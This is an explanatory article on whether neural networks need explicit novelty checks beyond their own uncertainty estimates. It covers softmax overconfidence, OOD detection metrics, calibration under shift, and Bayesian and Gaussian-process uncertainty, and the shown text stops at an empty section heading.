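# Do neural networks need explicit novelty checks beyond their own uncertainty estimates?

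## What is the difference between uncertainty and novelty?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training tunes until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers use these networks in medical devices, vehicles and industrial equipment, where they will sooner or later receive an input unlike any of those examples. Most networks already produce some measure of uncertainty with each output. Researchers disagree on whether that measure is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, or whether a safe system also needs a separate component that compares each input with the training data.

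Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs is given a photograph of an airplane. The network computes one raw score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. Logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, for example, become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Because the two probabilities always sum to one, the network cannot assign any probability to "neither". The airplane may get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, which indicate uncertainty, or 0.99 and 0.01, which indicate confidence. Hodge and Austin (2004), in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, explain that an ordinary classifier places an example of an unseen class in one of the classes it has learned, so the novelty goes undetected. Such classifiers rely on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution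 Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, which is that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Two different probabilities

Write x for the input and y for the label. The classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A different quantity, p(x), expresses how plausible the input itself is under the distribution of the training data. (For images p(x) is a density, so only comparisons between its values mean anything.) The rules of probability join them in one equation:

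p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Either factor can be high while the other is low. A sharp portrait of a tabby scores high on both. A dim photograph of a small furry animal may be typical of the training set, so p(x) is high, but p(y|x) is near 0.5. With the airplane, p(x) is close to zero and p(y|x) can take any value, because the equation doesn't constrain it.

A native uncertainty estimate uses a network's own predictions to measure how uncertain its answer is. The simplest is softmax confidence, the largest of the output probabilities. Others are the entropy of those probabilities (how evenly they spread over the labels), the maximum logit, the energy score (one number that pools all the logits), the variance of a Bayesian network's predictions, and the disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same task. An explicit novelty check scores how closely the input resembles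 the training data, regardless of what the network predicts.

A score is native if it is computed from the network's predictions, and explicit if it measures distance or density in feature space. Many novelty checks are therefore explicit even though they use the network's own features, the numbers it computes from an input just before its final layer. Researchers do not always draw this distinction. In *Position*, a paper arguing that predictive uncertainty is not enough, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) list three incompatible meanings that researchers have given to "epistemic uncertainty": the number of plausible models, the disagreement among models, and low density in feature space. Under the third meaning, a novelty check is an uncertainty estimate by definition, so the dispute over whether networks need both is only about terminology.

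### Kinds of doubt, kinds of shift

Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt due to noise or ambiguity in the data, which more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt due to limited knowledge of the right model, which more data can reduce. The usual mathematical treatment splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between the models

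The standard reading of an ensemble's uncertainty treats the average entropy of the networks' predictions as aleatoric and their disagreement, measured as mutual information, as epistemic. For example, suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies photographs as cat or dog. On a photograph too dark to make out, both networks give each class a probability of 0.5. Each prediction has 1 bit of entropy, and so does their average, so the uncertainty is 1 bit aleatoric and 0 bits epistemic. On a photograph of a rare breed, one network gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1. Their average prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has none, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Training on more pictures of the breed would bring the networks into agreement, but training on more dark pictures would not make the dark photograph easier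 to classify.

If both networks happen to give cat a probability of 1 for the airplane, both parts of the uncertainty are zero. Even when the networks do show doubt, entropy over K labels cannot exceed log K. For two labels that is 1 bit, which the dark photograph has already reached. One of the main objections Aldomà and colleagues raise is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can occupy the same range of uncertainty, so a high value does not identify an input as novel. The limit applies to entropy and softmax confidence but not to the maximum logit or the energy score, which have no fixed upper bound, so the argument is weaker for those estimates.

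An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. An input can be OOD in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class absent from training, so no available label is correct. Under covariate shift, it looks different from the training data, but a known label still applies. For example, suppose a classifier is trained to label daylight photographs as "cat" or "dog". It will get 100 photographs of airplanes all wrong, but it might get 80 right out of 100 photographs of cats and dogs at night. A check that rejects both batches prevents 100 errors on the airplanes, but on the night photographs it prevents 20 errors and discards 80 correct answers.

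Several research fields study these problems under different names. In open-set recognition, as Salehi and colleagues define it, a model trains on some of the classes in a dataset, say six of ten, and at test time must label inputs from those six correctly and flag inputs from the other four. Novelty detection in the strict sense is the extreme case with a single known class, "normal". OOD detection covers a broader range of tasks. In practice, authors use the terms interchangeably.

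### How to score a detector

Most experiments on novel inputs report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution pictures of cats get novelty scores of 1, 2 and 5, and two OOD pictures of airplanes get 4 and 6. The airplane scores higher in five of the six possible cat-airplane pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

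A working system needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and FPR@95 describes performance at one particular threshold. Set the cut-off so that the system accepts 95 of every 100 in-distribution inputs, then count the OOD inputs that slip through. If 30 of 100 airplanes pass, FPR@95 is 30%. Lower is better. (The "false positive" in the name is an OOD input that the system accepts, which confuses nearly everyone at first.)

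Neither figure depends on how common novel inputs are, but in deployment the share of alarms that are genuine does. Suppose one input in a thousand is novel and the detector just described processes 100,000 inputs. It catches 70 of the 100 novel inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the 99,900 familiar ones, which is 4,995 false alarms. About 1.4% of its alarms are therefore genuine.

Risk-coverage curves measure errors rather than novelty. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. A network that makes 2 mistakes in 10 predictions has a risk of 20% at full coverage. If it rejects its two most doubtful predictions and one of them was a mistake, coverage falls to 80% and risk falls to 12.5%, or one mistake in the remaining eight. With a good uncertainty score, risk falls steeply as coverage shrinks.

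Aldomà and colleagues drew such curves for a mixture of 80% in-distribution and 20% OOD images. They trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and took the OOD images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty gave the weakest curve. Aleatoric uncertainty and plain softmax confidence both did better, the reverse of what the textbook definitions would suggest. Multiplying the predicted probability by the true input density p(x) did much better still, but no deployed system has the true density, and the paper presents that curve only as an upper bound. The test also favors p(x) because a house number has no correct CIFAR-10 label, so accepting one is always an error. The result shows how much a perfect novelty check could add when the network cannot classify any of the OOD inputs correctly,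 but not how much of that gain a real check would deliver.

### Where the question came from

Concern about novel inputs predates deep learning by about two decades. Bishop's *Neural network validation* (1993) addressed a problem that was keeping neural networks out of industry, the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would "continue to generate reliable outputs once it is in routine use". Bishop named novel input data as an important potential source of errors and asked how the degree of novelty relates to the reliability of the output. He proposed a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty in a 1993 conference paper, published as *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), and in a journal article with the same title (1994).

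Hodge and Austin set out the reasoning behind it. A network of this kind learns by minimizing the squared difference between its output y(x) and the target t. With unlimited data, that error comes apart into two terms:

error = ∫ [y(x) − ⟨t|x⟩]² p(x) dx + ∫ [⟨t²|x⟩ − ⟨t|x⟩²] p(x) dx

Here ⟨t|x⟩ is the average target for input x. The second term is the scatter of the targets around their average, now called aleatoric uncertainty, which no network can remove. Training can shrink the first term, which is weighted by the density p(x). An error of 10 units in a region that holds one ten-thousandth of the data adds 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the total error. An error of only 0.1 units across the rest of the data adds about the same amount. Training therefore constrains the output tightly where examples are dense and hardly at all where they are sparse. Bishop's procedure estimates p(x) from the training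 inputs and treats a low value as a sign that the network is extrapolating. A low value means that training has given no grounds for relying on the output, though the output may still be correct by chance.

Bishop demonstrated the procedure on the problem of monitoring oil flow in multi-phase pipelines, which carry oil together with substances such as water and gas. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes this kind of measurement, in which gamma-ray beams cross the pipe and a network calculates from the readings how much of each component is present. Simpler methods fail at this because the components can be arranged in so many ways. This variety also makes novelty a practical danger, because a pipe may later hold an arrangement that was missing from the training set.

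At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, met the problem in the large antennas that track spacecraft. A small network sorted sensor readings into a normal state and three known faults. An antenna can fail in thousands of ways, though, and Smyth observed that models which estimate only the probability of each class given the data have "no built-in mechanism" for detecting data unlike their training set. The remedy was to add a density model and an extra state, "unknown". The network's probabilities then apply only on condition that the true state is one of the known ones, and the system scales them down accordingly:

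p(state | x) = p(state | x, known) × [1 − p(unknown | x)]

In the cat and dog case, if the density model gives the airplane a 0.9 probability of being "unknown", the probability of cat falls from 0.88 to 0.088 and the probability of dog falls from 0.12 to 0.012. The output then includes "neither" as an option.

During a trial on a 34-meter antenna at Goldstone, California, the combined system assigned about two minutes of data to the unknown state. Later inspection of the sensor data found large, unexplained transients. The network without a density model also detected a departure from the normal state at that moment, but misidentified it as one of the known faults. A density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined system but was significantly worse at telling the known ones apart. By Smyth's own account, the weakness is that the designer must specify in advance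 how data from the unknown state would be distributed, without a sound basis for doing so.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that a network's own uncertainty estimates are enough. They argue that a well-made network should become less certain away from its training data, so a separate novelty check would add overhead and false alarms for little gain. *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995) attributes to Bishop a conjecture that lends this view some support, namely that the variance due to uncertain parameters is inversely related to the density of the training data. If that held generally, an error bar would double as a novelty score. Aldomà and colleagues, who oppose this view, concede that models of p(x) for images are often poor, especially in the sparse regions where a novelty check would most need them.

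Proponents of a separate novelty check argue that p(y|x) gives the probability of a label once the input is given, so even a better estimate of it cannot be relied on to reveal that the input is unlike the training data. Defenders of the network's own uncertainty can accept this and still argue that, in practice, trained networks are uncertain on novel inputs often enough to be safe. Experiments are needed to test that claim.

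Others would drop novelty as the target. They argue that wrong answers are what harm people, so a runtime monitor (a component that watches a deployed model and can reject its output or trigger a fallback) should aim at failure detection, which means flagging predictions that are likely to be wrong, whether or not the input is novel. Suppose the classifier gets 95 of 100 daylight photographs right and 80 of the 100 night photographs. A check that separates night from day perfectly has an AUROC of 1, but if it rejects every night photograph, it discards 80 correct answers and still lets 5 errors through. A perfect error detector would reject only the 25 wrong answers. If airplanes replaced the night photographs, the perfect novelty check would still miss the 5 daylight errors, but every answer it rejected would be wrong.

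## Why can a network be confident about unfamiliar inputs?

Softmax responds only to the differences between logits. For each label, it raises the number e to the power of the logit, then divides by the sum of those powers over all labels. With two labels, the confidence in the higher-scoring one simplifies to

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the higher logit minus the lower one. Logits of 3 and 1 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of −7 and −9. An airplane that scores very low as a cat and slightly lower as a dog can therefore still come out as 88% cat. Confidence also rises quickly, since a gap of 5 already gives 0.993. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that this makes evenly spread probabilities rare, even for inputs that belong to no class. When they fed random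 noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

Training does not correct this, because the usual loss for classifiers, like the squared error that Hodge and Austin analyze, depends only on the training examples. The classifier loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, averaged over those examples. A cat that gets a probability of 0.88 for "cat" adds 0.13 to the sum, and one that gets 0.12 adds 2.12. An airplane outside the training set adds nothing, so training never penalizes a confident answer about it.

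*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that training data alone cannot guarantee correct labels in a region of inputs that occurs in deployment but never in training. Two tasks can agree on all the training data and have opposite labels throughout that region. A learner that sees only the training data will produce the same network for both tasks, so the network must be wrong in the region for at least one of them. The proof does not address confidence, and the network could in principle give every label the same probability there. Whether it does depends on how its logits behave away from the training data.

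### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common family, approaches 1 as the input moves away from the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network alternates these units with layers that compute weighted sums.

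The proof starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. Each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so as long as the same units stay positive, the whole network computes a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row, v_k, for each label k. When the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, a different formula applies. Finitely many units have finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

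As α grows, the scaled input αx moves outward along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region the logit for label k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k·x is the sum of the entries of x weighted by the row v_k. Let m be the label with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over any other label j is

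gap = α(v_m·x − v_j·x) + (a_m − a_j)

The first bracket is positive and constant along the ray, so the gap grows in proportion to α. The confidence in label m is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other labels). Every term in that sum shrinks toward zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose the input is a single number x, the training examples lie between 0 and 4, and the logit gap between cat and dog is 0.5x. At x = 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is about 0.73. At x = 20 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995, although the nearest training example is at least 16 units away. Dividing the logits by a constant only moves the effect to larger values of x. With a constant of 5, the confidence at x = 20 falls to 0.88, but at x = 200 it is again almost exactly 1.

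The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, because it fails only if two labels' logits always change by exactly the same amount within a region. The result holds for almost every x. The exceptions are directions in which two labels tie for the largest v_k·x. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. The proof covers convolutional and residual networks and the usual kinds of pooling, but not the smooth activation functions and attention layers that many newer models use.

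It also leaves some doubt about whether scores that depend on the size of the logits can detect unfamiliar inputs. If v_m·x is positive, the maximum logit grows along with the confidence, and a detector based on it would treat the input as increasingly familiar. If v_k·x is negative for every label, the maximum logit falls, and the detector would flag the input as unfamiliar.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes uncertain far from its training examples. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to one of the training examples and γ is a positive constant. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K labels gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues conclude that the ReLU architecture causes the overconfidence. Special training on noise images usually moved the overconfidence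 further from the training data but did not remove it.

### Confidence on real images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers clipped them back into it, over 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. The limit on pixel values therefore does not by itself prevent high confidence on unfamiliar images, though a camera would rarely produce noise of this kind.

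A deployed network is more likely to receive ordinary images of a kind it wasn't trained on, and many of these lie close to the training data. The digit network was least confident about the images that looked least like digits, the opposite of the pattern in the theorem. Its average confidence was 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.49 on gray photographs of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 network did worse, averaging 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographed house numbers, where its FPR@95 was 78%. The theorem shows that ReLU networks are not guaranteed to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

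### The maximum-softmax baseline

A detector can work with misleading probabilities as long as novel inputs usually score lower than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel based the field's standard baseline on this observation. Their detector treats an input as out-of-distribution if its softmax confidence (the maximum softmax probability) is below a threshold. It needs no retraining and no extra model. They tested it on images, text and speech, with results that varied widely:

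| Training data | Novel inputs | Mean confidence on novel inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 65% | 0.75 |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

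Confidence can rank inputs usefully even when it is wrong as a probability. A confidence of 91% is far too high for noise images, but most real digits scored higher still, so a strict threshold separates the two fairly well. The detector did worst on weblogs, whose style is close to newswire. Accepting the weblog text was not necessarily a mistake, because that network labeled parts of speech, and the same labels apply to weblogs. Confidence also separated right from wrong predictions on familiar test images, with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits and 0.93 for CIFAR-10.

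Later papers reported large improvements. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which slightly alters the input in the direction that raises confidence, then rescales the logits. In its main test, the share of novel images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. But as Hein and colleagues note, ODIN used different settings for each test dataset. A deployed system cannot do that, because nobody knows in advance which novel inputs it will receive.

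In their 2021 survey, Salehi and colleagues still described the baseline as "nontrivial to surpass". Li, Lu and colleagues severely criticize detection methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), but they also state that simple scores such as maximum softmax tend to match the best results, including on the more demanding benchmarks. One likely reason is that entropy, the maximum logit and the energy score are all computed from the same logits. If a novel image produces the same logits as a familiar one, no formula applied to those logits can tell the two images apart.

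### Why calibration does not settle the matter

One way to correct misleading probabilities is to calibrate the network, which means making its confidence match its accuracy. In a calibrated network, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To compute it, we group predictions by confidence and average the difference between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If half of the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.6 for both, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

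Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides all logits by a single number T, which engineers choose to fit held-out familiar data. With two labels, this shrinks every gap in the same proportion, so inputs keep the same order of confidence and the AUROC for detecting novel inputs does not change. With more labels, the order can shift. In the two-label case, no value of T can give the right confidence for an airplane, because the accuracy on airplanes is zero and the larger of two probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.5.

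Under covariate shift, inputs still have a correct label, so calibration is possible. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether temperature scaling, a correction fitted on familiar data, still works on shifted data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Calibration error after temperature scaling was low under mild distortion but grew considerably with stronger distortion. The corrected networks were still better calibrated than uncorrected ones. In a separate test, digit classifiers using most of the methods they compared were highly confident about wholly unfamiliar characters.

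Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models are underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. Without this correction, the recent models' calibration error went down on distorted images, because accuracy fell faster than confidence and the gap between them narrowed. For instance, a network with 80% confidence and 90% accuracy on clear images might have 73% confidence and 75% accuracy in fog. Its calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0.02, even though its confidence drops by only 7 points while its accuracy drops by 15. If temperature scaling had first raised its confidence to 90% on clear images, it might be 84% confident in fog, and the error there would be 0.09.

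Similarly, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of EVA, another recent model, by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two strongest levels of distortion. Good calibration under shift may also depend on the data the models were trained on earlier. After Hekler and colleagues adapted several networks to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error in both recent and older designs.

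Adding some unfamiliar data can make a correction work better. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different staining protocol for tissue samples. They enlarged the calibration data by about 10% with photographs of textures. For single networks, this improved calibration under shift, even on medical images that look nothing like the textures, but it often worsened calibration on familiar data. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated throughout.

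Pretraining did not prevent a failure in a more recent test on satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 fixed image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained. On two of the datasets, the average calibration error of encoders pretrained on images of the Earth rose from 0.023 on clear images to 0.44 under moderately severe simulated cloud. For general-purpose encoders, it rose from 0.024 to 0.25. Temperature scaling could not offset these increases. At the heaviest cloud level, accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule that rejected low-confidence predictions still accepted nearly all predictions. Thick cloud may hide the ground so completely that no classifier could identify the right label, but a useful confidence score would then have been low enough for the rule to reject the image.

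### Familiar but uncertain, novel but confident

Li and colleagues argue that a better score computed from the outputs cannot solve the problem, because such scores measure doubt about the label rather than novelty. (They make a parallel objection to distances between features.)

Uncertainty about a familiar input can be justified. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a cup, but carry only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out the images to which more than one label applies. The networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar images. When the networks' uncertainty scores were used to separate these images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from outside the 1,000 training classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, close to chance. The test was deliberately hard because it used only the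 most ambiguous familiar images, and the same scores did better on the full ImageNet test set. But a deployed system that rejects uncertain inputs as novel would reject these ambiguous images first.

Novel inputs can produce high confidence. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks classified many images of dogs as trucks, with confidences that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks. Much larger networks trained on ImageNet failed in the same way on close-up photographs of striped surfaces, where all the output-based scores performed near chance at detecting novelty. A person can easily see that a striped surface looks nothing like an animal or a vehicle. An image can apparently be very different from the training data and still contain a pattern that the network strongly associates with one class.

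Li and colleagues measured how common such failures are by testing 14 ImageNet models on three sets of novel images: textures, iNaturalist plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD. Maximum softmax had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, entropy and the energy score all averaged more than 60%. A random score would have an FPR@95 of 95%, so the outputs carry some information about novelty, but a system that relied on them with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would miss most novel ones.

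The figure was even worse, about 95%, for a language model used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence pairs treated as novel came from image captions, but the same three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral) still applied to them. The result shows that the scores could not be used to tell the two sources apart, but not whether the accepted answers were wrong.

Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers were generally better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as measured by the AUROC of maximum softmax. This supports those who expect a well-made network to be less confident about such inputs without a separate check. Among the most accurate models, however, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied more and depended heavily on the pretraining data. It jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which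 ImageNet-OOD takes its images, because those models had already been trained on the supposedly novel classes.

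## Do Bayesian networks and ensembles detect novelty on their own?

Many networks can fit the same training data equally well. If they agree about cats and dogs but disagree about the airplane, the disagreement could show that the airplane is novel without a separate check on the input. Bayesian networks and ensembles both use this idea.

A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of values. The designer chooses the prior, which is the distribution before training. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give the posterior, which favors weights that explain the data well. The network averages its predictions over the posterior, and the spread of those predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of practical size, so engineers approximate it. An ensemble is a simpler substitute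 that uses a few networks, trained from different random starting points, in place of samples from the posterior.

### Error bars that follow the data

When a Bayesian network predicts a number, its error bar has two components:

variance of the prediction = variance due to uncertain weights + variance of the noise

Williams and colleagues studied how the weight variance depends on where the training data lie. They analyzed models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, y(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x). Training adjusts only the weights, which makes the Bayesian calculation exact:

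weight variance at x = φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x), where A = αI + β Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here φ(x) is the list of function values at x, and the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ. The constant α sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero, and β is one divided by the noise variance. The training targets do not appear in the formula, so for a given noise level the error bars depend only on the positions of the training inputs, as a novelty score would.

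The link to density is easiest to see if we divide the input range into bins that do not overlap. Let each function equal h inside its own bin and zero elsewhere. A training point then adds βh² to the entry of A for its own bin and nothing to the others, so a bin with n points has the entry nβh² + α. The formula becomes

weight variance = h² / (nβh² + α)

With h = α = 1 and β = 100, the noise variance is 0.01 and the results are:

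| Training points in the bin | Weight variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0199 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

When n is large, α hardly matters and the weight variance is close to 1/(nβ). The number of points in a bin, n, is roughly N·p(x)·V, where N is the size of the training set, p(x) is the density and V is the bin's width. The weight variance is therefore about 1/(βN·p(x)·V), which is inversely proportional to the density. In this case a Bayesian error bar contains the same information as Bishop's novelty score, so the designer does not need a second model.

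Williams and colleagues derived a similar approximate result for overlapping functions, then tested it on inputs drawn from a density with two peaks. They fitted three models with 16 functions each and a small neural network with two hidden units. In all four, the inverse of the weight variance closely followed the density. They also proved that, for weighted-sum models, adding a training point never increases the weight variance at any input.

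They acknowledge that the inverse relation holds at best where data are dense, and there it has little effect on the error bar. As the number of points per bin rises from 10 to 100, the weight variance in the table falls by a factor of ten, but the total variance falls only from 0.0110 to 0.0101 because most of it is noise. This change would be hard to detect from the full error bar, so a system would have to monitor the weight variance separately. In sparse regions, where a novelty score matters most, the approximation fails because the prediction starts to depend on distant training points.

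Another problem is that a single stray training point makes the model highly confident in the region around it. In the table, one point removes 99% of the weight variance. The model assumes the same noise level everywhere and estimates it mainly from the dense regions, so it treats an isolated measurement as being as precise as the rest. Williams and colleagues point this out and suggest letting the noise estimate vary with the input. A density estimate would still give the region around the stray point a low value, since it holds only one point out of perhaps a thousand.

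Early work on safety assessment nevertheless covered error bars. Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, commissioned research at Aston University on how to assess software that contains neural networks. The resulting thesis, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997), has a chapter on building a safety case, with sections on failure rates and error bars but none on novelty detection. Fischer covers models of data density in a chapter on data analysis, partly because some methods of computing error bars need them.

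Bayesian uncertainty still has strong support. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes for a University of Groningen course, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that "the premier method for out of distribution detection should be model uncertainty", because it directly measures the model's knowledge. The notes include a test of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results. A network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but it assigned very low uncertainty to some of the clothing pictures. Valdenegro-Toro also describes density estimation as the best method in theory but difficult in practice.

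### Uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, dispute that Bayesian uncertainty has any built-in connection with novelty. In their example, a model allows only two hypotheses, g and h, which differ at every possible input. The data come from g and cover a limited range. Once the data have ruled out h, the model is certain of g both inside and outside that range.

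For example, suppose a model considers only two hypotheses, g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1. A few accurate measurements between 0 and 4 are enough to reject h, and the model is then as certain at x = 1,000 as at x = 2. This inference is valid, and if one of the two hypotheses is true, the prediction at 1,000 is also correct. But the model's uncertainty doesn't indicate that 1,000 is far from the data.

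A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so many researchers expect the ones that fit the data to disagree on other inputs. D'Angelo and Henning reply that the prior over functions determines how much they disagree and where. That prior follows from the architecture and the prior over weights, and a designer who chooses these for other reasons may get one that is unsuitable for detecting novelty.

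To test this without the errors of approximate inference, they used the fact that a Bayesian network with a suitable prior becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its posterior can be computed exactly. Its kernel, k(x, x′), measures how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together before training. The uncertainty at x starts at k(x, x), and training points that the kernel links to x reduce it.

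With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the link depends only on the distance d between two inputs, k = e^(−d²/2l²), where l is a length that the designer sets. After one training point with noise variance s²,

variance at x = 1 − e^(−d²/l²) / (1 + s²)

With l = 1 and s² = 0.01, the variance is 0.0099 at the training point, the same as in the bin example. It rises to 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. D'Angelo and Henning describe the uncertainty of such a process as roughly a constant minus an estimate of p(x). The uncertainty therefore works much like an explicit novelty check, although they warn that the density estimate probably becomes far worse for inputs with many dimensions.

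A ReLU network has a different kernel, which does not behave like a measure of distance between inputs. Its uncertainty before training also varies from input to input. A straight line through the origin, y = wx, shows how this can go wrong. With α = 1, β = 100 and one training point at x = 10, the formula of Williams and colleagues gives a variance due to weight uncertainty of x²/10,001. That is about 0.01 at the training point, 0.0001 at x = 1 and zero at x = 0. The model is most certain at x = 0, where it has no data, because every line it allows passes through the origin. At x = 1,000 the variance is about 100, so the model does flag very large inputs.

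ReLU networks are much more flexible than a straight line, but D'Angelo and Henning found that their uncertainty also followed the data poorly. On artificial data in two clusters, the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network matched the clusters less closely than that of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. They found similar patterns in networks of ordinary width using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from a posterior, so a better approximation of the posterior would not remove the problem.

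They also applied an infinitely wide ReLU network to pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain test digit received much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, which shows that the two groups' uncertainties overlap but not how often the network would confuse them. In an earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe acknowledge that their experiments cover only low-dimensional problems. They add that Bayesian networks are often only marginally better than ordinary ones at detecting novelty in practice.

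A different architecture can help uncertainty track novelty. Networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and in the two-cluster test their uncertainty looked almost the same as with that kernel. Networks built from radial basis units also came close, but their uncertainty fell toward the edges of the region, when it should rise for novel inputs. The prior over weights also matters. D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two different priors and obtained very different uncertainties away from the data, although both versions fitted the data well. A designer who wants uncertainty to track novelty must therefore build in some notion of which inputs are close to each other, much as an explicit novelty check requires.

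Such a prior may also make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning compared two Gaussian processes on data from a repeating pattern, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the function repeats. The periodic process had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but it stayed confident far outside the training range. If the pattern continues there, that confidence is justified, and a novelty check that rejected those inputs would discard correct answers. But if the pattern stops, neither the training data nor the periodic process's uncertainty would indicate the change.

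### Is there a limit to how much an ensemble can disagree?

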